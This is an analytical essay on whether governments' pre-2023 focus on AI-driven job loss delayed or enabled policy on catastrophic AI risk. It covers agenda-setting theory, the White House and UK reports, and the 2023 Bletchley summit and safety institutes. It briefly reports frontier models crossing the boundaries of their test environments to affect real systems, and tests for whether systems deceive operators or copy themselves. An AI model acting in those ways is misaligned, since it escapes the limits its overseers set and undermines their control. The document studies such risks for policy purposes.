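# Whether treating AI as a jobs problem before 2023 delayed or enabled policy on catastrophic AI risk

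## How governments discussed AI between 2013 and 2023

For most of the decade after 2013, governments concerned about the large-scale effects of artificial intelligence (AI) focused on employment. Ministers, legislators and their advisers asked how many jobs machines would take, who would lose them, and what retraining or income support should follow. Meanwhile, a smaller group of scientists warned that people might build AI systems they could not control. Few governments had an office or a budget for addressing that risk until 2023. Within a few days that year, the United Kingdom and the United States announced institutes to test advanced AI and joined more than two dozen other countries in a declaration on its dangers.

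The years governments spent treating AI as a jobs problem may have left them without anyone who understood the control problem or was responsible for it. Or those years may have produced the offices, advisers and habits that the 2023 efforts used. Or perhaps the earlier discussion mattered little, because ChatGPT and a public warning with famous signatories would have led governments to act in 2023 whatever they had been discussing in 2016.

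### The automation framing

A frame is a way of describing an issue that implies what the problem is, who should handle it and what would fix it. In the automation framing, governments treat AI mainly as a cause of job loss, retraining needs and inequality. This implies that labour economists are the relevant experts, that a business, labour or education department should take charge, and that the remedy is training, a better safety net or faster growth.

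Official papers repeatedly cite the estimate that about 47 per cent of US employment was at risk of computerisation. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a University of Oxford study, reached that figure by estimating the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations.

Staff from five White House offices, including the Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The report cited estimates that 9 to 47 per cent of jobs were under threat over the next decade or two. The higher estimate was Frey and Osborne's, published at Oxford in 2013. The lower one came from researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, who looked at the separate tasks within each job and found few jobs that machines could take over entirely.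 On the Oxford figures, 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure, compared with 4 per cent of those paying over $40. The report recommended investing in AI, educating and training Americans for future jobs, and helping workers through the transition so that the gains were widely shared.

The 2016 White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* includes a box headed "The End of Work?" about AI systems that could substitute for most human labour. It calls this scenario speculative and treats the consequence as one of income, since society might need some way other than wages to share out resources. Elsewhere, in a list of the kinds of jobs AI might create, the report notes that machines that learn may need supervision so that they do not diverge from their intended uses, which is quite close to a statement of the control problem.

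The officials who signed the covering letter thought machines were unlikely to match human intelligence across the board within 20 years, or before about 2036. The document doesn't discuss loss of control, partly because it followed reports of October 2016 that dealt with wider questions about AI.

British MPs used the same frame in 2019 but had nearly the opposite worry. The House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee wrote in *Automation and the future of work* (2019) that the country's problem was too few robots, with 10 for every million hours worked in 2015, against 167 in Japan. The committee wanted a national robot strategy, advice for small firms, and a large expansion of retraining and lifelong learning. The government's reply, in the committee's *Automation and the future of work* (2020), kept to this frame. Ministers listed £447 million committed since 2014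 to robotics and autonomous systems, agreed that automation was essential to productivity, and rejected a single automation strategy as too blunt.

The MPs chose to study physical automation and left the broader subject of AI to a House of Lords committee that had reported the year before, so their report is poor evidence of what British politicians thought about AI as a whole. It does show that people with different opinions can share a frame. Those who feared robots and those who wanted more of them could still agree on which department should act and which experts it should call.

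### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and what counts as policy

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, either because someone misuses a system (for example, to help make a biological weapon) or because of how the system itself behaves. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an advanced AI system. General AI, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

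Specialists do not agree on where loss of control begins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for advanced systems that come to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the literature and found that definitions differ on how capable the system must be, on whether weak oversight is enough, and on whether people could ever recover. They proposed a scale with three degrees:

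- "Deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and which people could contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- "Strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction.

When governments began discussing loss of control depends on how the term is defined. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress counts a system behaving contrary to its instructions as loss of control. Under that definition, the White House was already discussing the subject in 2016, when it remarked on supervising machines. Almost nothing that governments wrote before 2023 addressed loss of control in the strict sense.

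Loss of control could also happen slowly, which complicates the contrast with jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose their own authority. The Singapore text also allows for a gradual route, in which AI systems accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence. Mass automation could well be part of such a process. An official who studied automation in 2016 was looking at wages and retraining, but that work was closer to the passive version than the word "jobs" suggests.

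Bengio and colleagues now discuss loss of control and labour market impacts in separate sections, classing the first as a malfunction and the second as a systemic risk. Loss of control is also no longer only a matter of thought experiments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that researchers have documented frontier models that crossed the intended boundaries of test environments and affected real systems.

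A minister who mentions catastrophe in a speech has not made policy on it. Four kinds of action count:

- Dedicated staff, meaning people whose job is this risk and who know the technology.
- Model testing, in which a government examines advanced systems for dangerous abilities. A body that does this is an AI Safety Institute, or AISI.
- Legal duties on developers. Stix and colleagues point to California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers must identify and report, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which treats it as a risk that companies must assess and mitigate. Both date from 2025.
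- International agreements that name the risk.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans for the institute's staff to test whether AI systems could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene. But it gave the institute no legal power, stating that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

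### The main dates

- September 2013: Frey and Osborne publish their estimate.
- 2014: The physicist Stephen Hawking and the scientists Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warn that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cites their warning as proof that the concern is an old one.
- October to December 2016: The White House publishes its reports on AI, the one on automation last.
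- September 2019: The Commons committee calls for more robots.
- November 2022: The company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that lets anyone try a capable general-purpose model.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The letter asks whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.
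- 30 May 2023: Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The text is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
- July 2023: President Biden announces voluntary safety commitments from leading American AI companies.
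- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agree a joint declaration.
- November 2023: The UK and the US announce their AI Safety Institutes. Vice-President Kamala Harris announces the American one at the summit on 1 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. Both institutes have since changed their names.

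Nine years separate the Oxford estimate from ChatGPT, and eleven months separate ChatGPT from Bletchley.

The summit's text went well beyond the automation papers. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and listed unintended issues of control among the causes. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that those attending had found misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability particularly pressing. The United States placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) tied it to an executive order the president had signed the same week. The British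 institute developed from a Frontier AI Taskforce from earlier in the year.

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, wrote in a foreword that the release of ChatGPT was "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and that rapid progress had come as a surprise. This could be an admission that years of talk about robots and retraining had misdirected the government's attention. It could equally be a sign that hardly anyone foresaw the jump, in which case the focus on jobs in 2016 made little difference. Nothing in the foreword favours either reading. Donelan was still concerned about jobs, and also warned that AI might change labour markets faster than any earlier technology.

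### Two counterfactuals

Whether the automation framing delayed or enabled policy on catastrophic AI risk depends on what would have happened if governments had framed AI differently. The framing delayed the policy if it would otherwise have come sooner or been better, and enabled the policy if it would otherwise have come later or been worse.

People who argue about whether treating AI as a jobs problem delayed or enabled policy on catastrophic risk tend to compare what happened with one of two alternatives, often without saying which. In one, governments give AI as much attention as they did, but focus on loss of control instead of jobs. In the other, governments do not discuss AI at all until 2023.

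Suppose a ministry hires ten people in 2018 to work on AI and skills. By 2023 they know the companies, can brief a minister, and have a budget line. Compared with a ministry that hired nobody, that is a real head start, and the automation framing gets the credit. Compared with a ministry that hired ten people in 2018 to study whether advanced systems would stay under human direction, the skills team seems to have lost five years. The automation framing will therefore look far more useful if the alternative was no discussion at all than if it was early work on human control of AI.

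Write P for how ready a government was at the end of 2023 to act on catastrophic risk. Then "enabled" means

P(jobs) > P(no discussion)

and "delayed" means

P(jobs) < P(loss of control).

Treating AI as a jobs problem could have both delayed and enabled policy on catastrophic risk. However, an earlier focus on catastrophic risk would not necessarily have produced that policy sooner. A government unit that studied loss of control in 2016 would not have had ChatGPT to examine, and might have lost credibility by focusing on systems nobody had yet built.

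P is also a bundle of at least four things, and the answer may differ for each:

- Expertise is part of state capacity, the people, money, access and legal powers that a government has to act on an issue. Economists who can model wages cannot necessarily test a model for deception, so the framing could have built the wrong skills.
- Ownership is the formal responsibility of a named office for an issue. An office with a remit for AI and growth might be easy to extend to catastrophic risk, or it might hold the territory and do nothing with it.
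- Legal powers over developers are a separate matter again. A government can fund retraining for a decade without acquiring the right to inspect a single model.
- Willingness to listen is the hardest to measure. Years of reports that treated AI as important could have prepared ministers to take the warnings of 2023 seriously. They could also have taught ministers that dramatic forecasts about AI end in a skills programme.

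The word "instead" in the first counterfactual implies that attention to jobs took the place of attention to loss of control. This displacement of one issue from the agenda by attention to another is called crowding out. If governments could easily have discussed both, the jobs debate displaced little discussion of loss of control, and the argument that it delayed policy needs another basis, such as whom governments hired.

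The answer also depends on what the government would have written instead. In December 2016 the president's advisers thought broadly human-level AI was unlikely within the next 20 years. If an administration with that view had decided against writing about automation, it might have written nothing further on AI, in which case no discussion would be the more realistic comparison. But a government that wanted to discuss loss of control could have drawn on the warning Hawking, Tegmark and Russell had published two years earlier.

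## The case that the jobs framing delayed policy on loss of control

Nobody seems to have argued in print, from beginning to end, that the automation framing delayed policy on loss of control. Scientists, former officials and political scientists have argued parts of the case, and the full version is a reconstruction from those parts:

1. Politicians who think of AI as a jobs problem give it to a labour, education or business department.
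2. The department hires people who know its subject, which means economists and skills specialists.
3. These people recommend the remedies they know, such as retraining and income support. Neither does anything about an AI system that its operators cannot correct or stop.
4. No office has the job of watching what AI systems can do, so a scientist who wants to warn the government about loss of control has nobody to send the warning to.
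5. Ministers can point to AI strategies and funded programmes. They believe they are already dealing with AI's large effects and don't ask what the programmes leave out.

Suppose a researcher writes to a minister in 2018 to warn that a company may soon build a system it can't control. The minister's staff forward the letter to the AI team, which sits in the business department and works on robots and skills. Someone there may find it alarming, but she has no money to check it and no colleague who could, and nobody will ask her a year later what she did about it. On this argument, the warning stalls even if nobody in government is foolish or hostile to it.

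### Why one view of an issue can last for years

The argument depends on research into agenda-setting, or how issues gain and lose the attention of the public, the media and government. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the field's best-known theory, punctuated equilibrium, to explain why most policies hardly change for years and then a few change abruptly.

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) start from the premise, in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, that governments, like people, can't think about everything at once. Governments cope by leaving most issues to small communities of specialists, who work in parallel and out of public view. Presidents and legislatures can take up only a few issues at a time. Cairney (2011) writes in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that when they focus on one issue, they have to ignore 99 others. He adds that economic issues such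 as unemployment always stay high on the agenda. Officials who describe AI in terms of jobs can therefore expect a hearing sooner than those who describe it in terms of machines that don't yet exist.

A policy image is roughly a frame plus its emotional appeal. A policy monopoly exists when one set of institutions handles an issue and a widely accepted image supports their claim to do so. The image and the institutions reinforce each other because the experts in charge keep describing the issue in a way that makes them relevant.

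Civilian nuclear power is the standard example. While Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, a small community controlled nuclear policy. Its monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, a proposal for the book that set out the theory, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) drew on decades of media coverage of issues such as pesticides and smoking. They argued that every policy has competing images but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time.

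For AI, the image would be a technology that raises output and takes jobs, and the institution would be a business or labour department. People who instead pictured systems that might escape human control would make little headway until something forced presidents and prime ministers to take up the issue. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) makes the related claim that narratives of AI risk constrain what governments do. But none of the three narratives it describes is mainly about lost jobs. They belong to people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI, and critics of present harms such as surveillance and bias.

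The theory fits AI less well than it fits nuclear power. The nuclear industry had a lot to lose if people came to see nuclear power differently, but it is hard to say who gained in 2016 from keeping loss of control out of a labour ministry. Specialists also work on thousands of issues in parallel, so a team that studies retraining doesn't stop another team from studying control. Attention is scarce mainly at the top of government. The delay argument is therefore stronger as a claim about which ministries were responsible for AI than as a claim that jobs took attention away from loss of control.

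The theory is also poor at identifying causes. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how US federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972, after press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings had all risen together. They say nobody can tell which of the three was the primary cause. Likewise, a long quiet period followed by a rush of activity in 2023 fits the theory whatever had kept governments quiet.

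### Evidence for the links in the chain

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff 2023) provides the best evidence of what American officials were paying attention to. Schiff coded 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, and counted the statistics and events that officials used to show that AI raised a problem. About 84 per cent of the statistics and 96 per cent of the events concerned what he calls traditional matters, such as the economy, the workforce and international competition. Warnings from people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present". Schiff also suggests that agencies interpret new questions through their usual norms and policy instruments, which is close to the idea that the department handling a problem shapes the remedy. He offers this as a preliminary explanation, and he was writing about ethics in general, not loss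 of control.

However, these officials were not thinking only about jobs. Schiff found the theme of innovation in 59 of the 63 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37. Worry about the workforce was one part of a wider view of AI as a source of growth and national advantage. If American officials neglected loss of control, enthusiasm for innovation explains the neglect at least as well as concern about employment does. (Schiff coded the documents alone, and nearly all of them came from the executive branch.)

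The jobs framing was still visible in Congress six months after ChatGPT's release. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records Senator Richard Blumenthal opening a hearing on 16 May 2023 by calling the displacement of millions of workers "perhaps the biggest nightmare" and raising the need for skill training and relocation. He later quoted OpenAI head Sam Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested to Altman that he might have had in mind the effect on jobs. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone (writing as jesswhittles) recalls that people mocked this suggestion all over Twitter.

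Blumenthal is perhaps the clearest case of a politician hearing a warning about extinction and taking it as one about employment. But thinking of jobs first did not stop him from asking for the tools that a policy on catastrophic risk needs. In the same opening remarks, he said that companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He and Josh Hawley later introduced the bill that defines loss of control.

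The claim that labour remedies don't address loss of control is better supported. Whittlestone points out that a universal basic income would give people without work money to live on, but would leave open how they would keep any power in an economy that AI systems run. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Job displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1 per cent of the threats it found. Almost all the rest concerned control in the workplace, falling behind in the AI economy, and skills gaps. Among calls for regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work. The sample covers only speech about work, so these members may have discussed loss of control elsewhere. Still, these seem to be the threats politicians think of when they approach AI through work.

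Some writers reject the separation between jobs and control. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, thinks that the two are basically one issue and that they happen together in likely scenarios. Whittlestone reaches a similar view, drawing on "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper about passive loss of control. On this view, a labour ministry that studied AI's effect on jobs thoroughly enough would have ended up studying loss of control too.

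A 2016 White House report came close to discussing loss of control, but its box "The End of Work?" covered only how to share out income, not who would be in charge. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the jobs framing shaped what officials noticed. However, staff from the science office helped write the report, so economists were not the only people who limited the discussion to income.

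### Who has argued parts of the case

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has advised both Downing Street and the White House, comes closest to supporting the delay view. CSER's *Stuart Russell on AI in the news* summarises a Davos interview in which he distinguished news stories about jobs and the economy from stories about how to give very capable AI systems values that match our own. At a London technology conference, he complained that governments had little idea how to prepare for AI. ITPro's article on the talk, *AI 'golden age' at risk from misinformation*, blames talk of job losses for drowning out real work on AI, but it blames talk of robot revolutions equally.

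*AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'* (Freeman, 2023) reports a more specific complaint that Russell had by May 2023. He said the British Foreign Office had talked to a lot of people and concluded that loss of control was plausible and extremely significant, but the government then announced a light-touch approach that welcomed the AI industry as if it were making cars. In this case part of the government had heard the warning and believed it, but a foreign ministry doesn't regulate technology companies.

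Russell's account is good evidence of a problem with ownership but weaker evidence against the jobs framing, because he blamed a wish to please industry. The delay was also short. When his remarks appeared, the government had already announced a taskforce on foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT), and the Bletchley summit was less than six months away.

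James Phillips, one of the outsiders brought into Downing Street by Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, gives a similar account. In The Spectator's *Mind games*, published just before the summit, he recalls that his team often spoke to AI researchers, some of whom were frightened by what they were building and did not know how to control it. The warnings therefore reached the centre of government, which counts against the claim that there was no one to receive them, but no one there had permanent responsibility for them. Phillips attributes the danger to companies that know the risks and are locked in a race.

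He also co-wrote the most direct published complaint about missing expertise, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a joint report for the former politicians Tony Blair and William Hague. According to Verdict, a news site, Blair and Hague wanted to replace the government's advisers on its AI Council and at the Alan Turing Institute, the national data science institute, because those advisers had "failed to anticipate the trajectory of progress". This counts against the delay view, because they were there for their knowledge of AI and data, not of labour economics. A government that had hired many such people in 2016 might have been just as surprised.

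AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes how policymakers until a few years ago took "AI risks" to mean proven harms, and cites American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 that never mention societal collapse. This supports the claim that catastrophic risk was missing from policy, although AlgorithmWatch thinks governments were right then and that companies later distracted them. Its critics and defenders can agree on the omission even if they disagree about whether it was a mistake.

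Governments may also have left no one responsible for loss of control for reasons unrelated to jobs. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online supplement to a book on extinction from AI, describes politicians who assume that engineers will solve the problem and engineers who assume that regulators will. If so, the risk could have gone unassigned even if no ministry had published anything on automation.

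### What should be true if the framing caused the delay

If the delay view is right, we would expect governments in 2023 to have lacked people who could test a frontier model, even where they had plenty who could model wages. We would also expect officials to have heard warnings that no office followed up, and the governments most attached to the jobs framing to have been the slowest to act.

If governments lacked experts and made nobody responsible for acting on warnings, that is only weak evidence that the jobs framing delayed policy, because almost any explanation of the years before 2023 would predict the same. British staffing figures can show how few specialists the government had, but it would probably have had few even if it had never heard of Frey and Osborne's work on automation.

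Differences between countries are more informative. Britain and the United States seem to count against the delay view, since official bodies in both wrote at length about automation, and these were the two countries that announced AI Safety Institutes in November 2023. African governments seem to fit the view better. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that their safety concerns cluster on near-term risks, including labour disruption, and that they pay little attention to frontier systems. But labour is only one of several such concerns, alongside disinformation, privacy, bias and cybersecurity, and a country without frontier AI companies has less reason to build a testing institute. Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than its neighbours have. Knowing whether its officials had ever worried less about jobs would help test the delay view.

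The complacency claim, that ministers thought they were already managing AI's large effects, has the least evidence. Experiments can test whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another, but their results may not apply to officials with programmes to defend. A memo in which someone rejected work on loss of control because an AI skills strategy already existed would be good evidence, but none seems to have been found.

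### Whether the framing caused the missing expertise

The main logical objection is that a government can lack experts on loss of control for reasons other than the jobs framing. In 2016 the president's advisers believed that human-level AI was probably more than 20 years away. Anyone who believes that will study jobs, which seem an immediate problem, and will hire nobody to work on loss of control, which seems remote. The belief then causes both the framing and the lack of experts, and the framing itself might have no effect.

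Barack Obama's remarks that October fit this explanation. He had told his national security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over, according to Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* (2016). Futurism's *Obama* quotes him saying that most people were worried about being replaced by a machine at work, not about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI outruns human understanding. He knew of the problem but thought it was too early to worry much about it, and the national security officials he raised it with do not see AI mainly as a jobs issue.

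The objection also complicates the counterfactual. Write B for the belief that advanced AI is decades away. To isolate the effect of the framing we would have to compare

P(jobs, given B) with P(loss of control, given B).

But a government that holds belief B will rarely organise its AI policy around loss of control, so the second quantity describes a case that would hardly ever occur. A government that didn't hold B might well have been readier in 2023, but the difference in belief could explain all of the difference in readiness.

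A defender of the delay view can reply that the jobs framing prolonged the belief, even if it didn't create it. A 20-year estimate was reasonable in 2016. AI systems then improved a great deal over the next six years, but few people in government had the job of revising the estimate, because those who worked on AI were counting jobs and funding courses. Phillips's experience gives the reply some support, since his team grew worried largely by talking to researchers, which takes neither a laboratory nor a large budget. How much blame the framing deserves depends on why nobody set up a permanent office to continue those conversations. It deserves some if officials thought AI belonged to the people working on skills, but much less if they mainly wanted the industry to grow, as Russell thought.

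## The case that the jobs framing enabled later policy on catastrophic risk

The case that the jobs framing enabled later policy on catastrophic risk starts from the idea that it gave politicians a reason to take AI seriously even if they didn't believe in machines cleverer than people. In 2018, a minister seeking money for AI policy could tell voters that machines might take their jobs, and they would understand the concern immediately. Many would have associated a warning that AI systems might one day escape human control with science fiction.

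On this view, the jobs framing led governments to set up inquiries, advisory bodies and offices to coordinate AI policy, and some officials got to know AI researchers and companies through this work. When alarm about catastrophic risk spread in 2023, governments therefore had statutes to amend, committees to consult and budgets to extend. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the president, had been meeting since May 2022, according to a member speaking at a Brookings (2023) event. Without such bodies, a government might have spent months deciding which department should lead.

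This view is fairly easy to defend because it compares what happened with a government that had not discussed AI at all before 2023. But that comparison leaves unclear how much credit belongs to the focus on jobs. Innovation was a theme in nearly all the American documents that Schiff coded, so Washington might well have opened AI offices without any forecasts about employment.

### Policy windows

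The theory behind the enabling view comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how the US federal government takes up new issues. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that Kingdon rejected the textbook sequence in which politicians identify a problem, officials work out the options and politicians choose the best one. He described three separate "streams" instead:

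- Problems, which compete for attention. An unexpected event can push one of them to the top of the agenda very quickly.
- Policies, which specialists develop slowly, often with a different problem in mind. They circulate drafts and revise them until the idea looks workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians.
- Politics, meaning the public mood, the party in power and whether those in office have a motive to act.

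Major policy change needs a recognized problem, an available policy and favorable politics at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them. Because attention shifts faster than anyone can design a policy, governments usually adopt one that already existed when the window opened and whose supporters had been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

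ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed fit the problem stream well. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and talk of a threat to humanity. Proponents of the enabling view add that the British and American governments could respond within months because they already had people and offices working on AI.

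Kingdon also thought that a dramatic event holds attention only if it reinforces the perception of a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Years of reports about robots may have put AI there. A minister who had read that AI would transform the economy perhaps needed less persuading in 2023 that it might also cause a catastrophe.

Kingdon's theory fits less well on policies. In the theory, specialists have a solution ready, but the automation debate had mainly produced proposals for retraining and income support, which were no use against catastrophic risk. The other common proposals in Schiff's documents were more research funding, wider access to datasets and a larger technical workforce. The automation debate could have left behind administrative structures, such as a committee or a budget line, that could be used for solutions developed by others.

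Schiff found that officials often gave economic reasons for work on privacy, transparency and trust, arguing that consumers would be slower to adopt AI they didn't trust. This gave agencies some reason to ask whether AI systems were reliable, although the argument was about growth rather than lost jobs.

Kingdon's theory is also rather easy to fit to events. Almost anyone could describe 2023 as three streams meeting, whether or not the older offices did anything useful. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles applying the theory between 2014 and 2022, and they report complaints that such studies lack rigour and don't define or measure its concepts consistently.

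Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, comes closest to making a general version of the enabling argument. He thinks the policy window that opened in late 2022 was too small for what safety advocates tried to get through it. He counts the AI Safety Institutes as the main success, because setting up an institution provokes less opposition than regulating an industry, and because an established body's recommendations will carry weight when the next window opens. The enabling view applies the same reasoning to bodies that governments founded before ChatGPT, though Leicht doesn't discuss those bodies.

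He also describes a drawback of warning early. Advocates who had stressed AI-designed pathogens lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risk. An early government office focused on loss of control might have lost credibility in the same way.

### Serving near-term and long-term concerns together

Several researchers argued before 2023 that work on AI's present effects and work on its distant dangers could help each other. They were responding to a dispute between people who thought talk of superhuman AI distracted from real harms and people who thought those harms were trivial compared with extinction. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed that they reconcile around their shared interest in AI.

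Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called the divide between near- and long-term concerns a mistake. They reasoned that the policies and collaborations people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so anyone worried about the long term should care about them. This supports the enabling view only if the effects are good, since early policy can also send later policy in the wrong direction. Jobs are also not prominent in the argument. The near-term examples in the abstract are privacy and algorithmic bias, although the references include Frey and Osborne's study.

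Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. Their examples of near-term issues (data privacy, bias, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons) leave out employment. The jobs debate of 2016 falls somewhere in the middle of their scheme, because it dealt with uncertain effects over a decade or two and with harm that was large but not catastrophic.

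This middle position supports the enabling view. To forecast automation, a government has to think about AI systems that don't exist yet, which it doesn't need to do when investigating a biased algorithm already in use. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends focusing on much the same range, effects 5 to 15 years away, because they are close enough to prepare for and far enough off to change. Unusually for this literature, it also names technological unemployment, listing it with bias and corporate power as forces that could lock in extreme inequality. But this article and Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper both address researchers, and neither claims that studying jobs will make a ministry better at handling catastrophic risk.

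Stix and Maas (2021) come closer to describing a mechanism in *Bridging the Gap*. They borrow the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means that people who disagree about principles agree on a particular decision. Such agreements suit urgent shared problems when people are unlikely to settle the underlying disagreement soon. Their historical model is the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists kept to a few concrete goals and built links with policymakers, and their work prepared the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

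Stix and Maas suggest four areas where such agreements on AI might work: norms for publishing risky research, military uses, the integrity of public debate, and citizens' freedom from manipulation. Employment isn't one of them, though they mention that job automation could become more disruptive as AI improves.

A labour economist wants to know which tasks AI systems can do in order to predict who will lose work, while a safety researcher wants to know which dangerous tasks they can do. Both could support a government office that measures AI abilities every year, without agreeing on why it matters. Edward Felten, who had just spent a year and a half as White House deputy chief technology officer, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that he had a project to improve forecasts of which types of job automation would affect, and when. A permanent government office doing such work might have noticed how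 fast language models were improving. But Felten was doing it at a university, and had taken his knowledge of the technology with him when he left government.

The condition about urgency is also a problem, because the president's advisers in 2016 saw human-level AI as a distant prospect and so had little reason to strike a bargain with people worried about it. Stix and Maas add that these agreements are stopgaps, which can break down when AI changes or become too vague to act on. They also warn that early ways of framing AI could become difficult to replace, which is closer to the delay view.

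Stix (2021) applies the argument to institutions in *Foundations for the Future*. She writes that governments often respond to unexpected events with the institutions and legal texts they already have, because this can be quicker than developing new ones. Early choices about institutions will therefore "*constrain* or *catalyse*" what governments can do later. This is probably the best published statement of how the enabling view would work, but it covers AI governance in general.

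Stix also sorts possible AI institutions into those that coordinate the work of others, those that analyse, those that develop policy, and those that investigate whether companies and governments obey the rules. The advisory bodies and coordinating offices that the enabling view relies on mostly belong in the first two groups. Testing frontier models is closer to investigation, which needs technical staff and access to the companies. If governments inherited anything useful from the jobs framing, it was more likely to be contacts and a willingness to listen than expertise or legal powers.

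### Who credits the earlier work

Barack Obama is the most prominent person to have connected the AI policy work of 2016 with that of 2023. When President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, Obama said in a statement that seven years earlier he had asked his chief science adviser to study AI, and that the resulting report "provided a framework" for thinking about technological change and adapting to it. Santa Cruz Works reprints the statement in *Obama on Biden's Executive Order*.

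An aide told ABC News that Obama had helped Biden's team with the order and pressed industry leaders on national security as well as bias and discrimination. Obama also met congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

This is decent evidence that interest in AI lasted from one administration to the next, but Obama was praising a report he had commissioned, and he credits a broad study of AI's role in the country's future without singling out the work on automation. In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted, he traces his conversations about AI to 2015 and 2016, when he was watching social media and the information revolution change people's lives. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House’s AI approach* (2023) dates his return to the subject to 2022, when he noticed large breakthroughs in AI tools and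 Biden urged him to consult with the administration. Those breakthroughs may have mattered more than anything the two men had read in 2016.

*A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a set of British notes from 2019, proposes policies for reducing extreme risks from transformative AI (TAI). It ends by predicting that a serious incident might one day lead the public to demand regulation, and suggests having proposals "at hand" by then, which is almost exactly Kingdon's advice.

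The notes credit the government for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, where civil servants were already researching AI and ethics. They describe but don't praise the Office for AI, which was closer to the jobs framing because it worked on skills, growth and adoption.

Routine work could prepare officials for extreme risks. Britain's nuclear regulator handles ordinary workplace safety as well as reactors, so its inspectors know the companies and can judge from small lapses how likely a large one is. An AI regulator could learn the same way. But inspectors learn this by visiting sites, and an office that funds retraining has no particular reason to inspect an AI company.

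### Offices that defend their old remit

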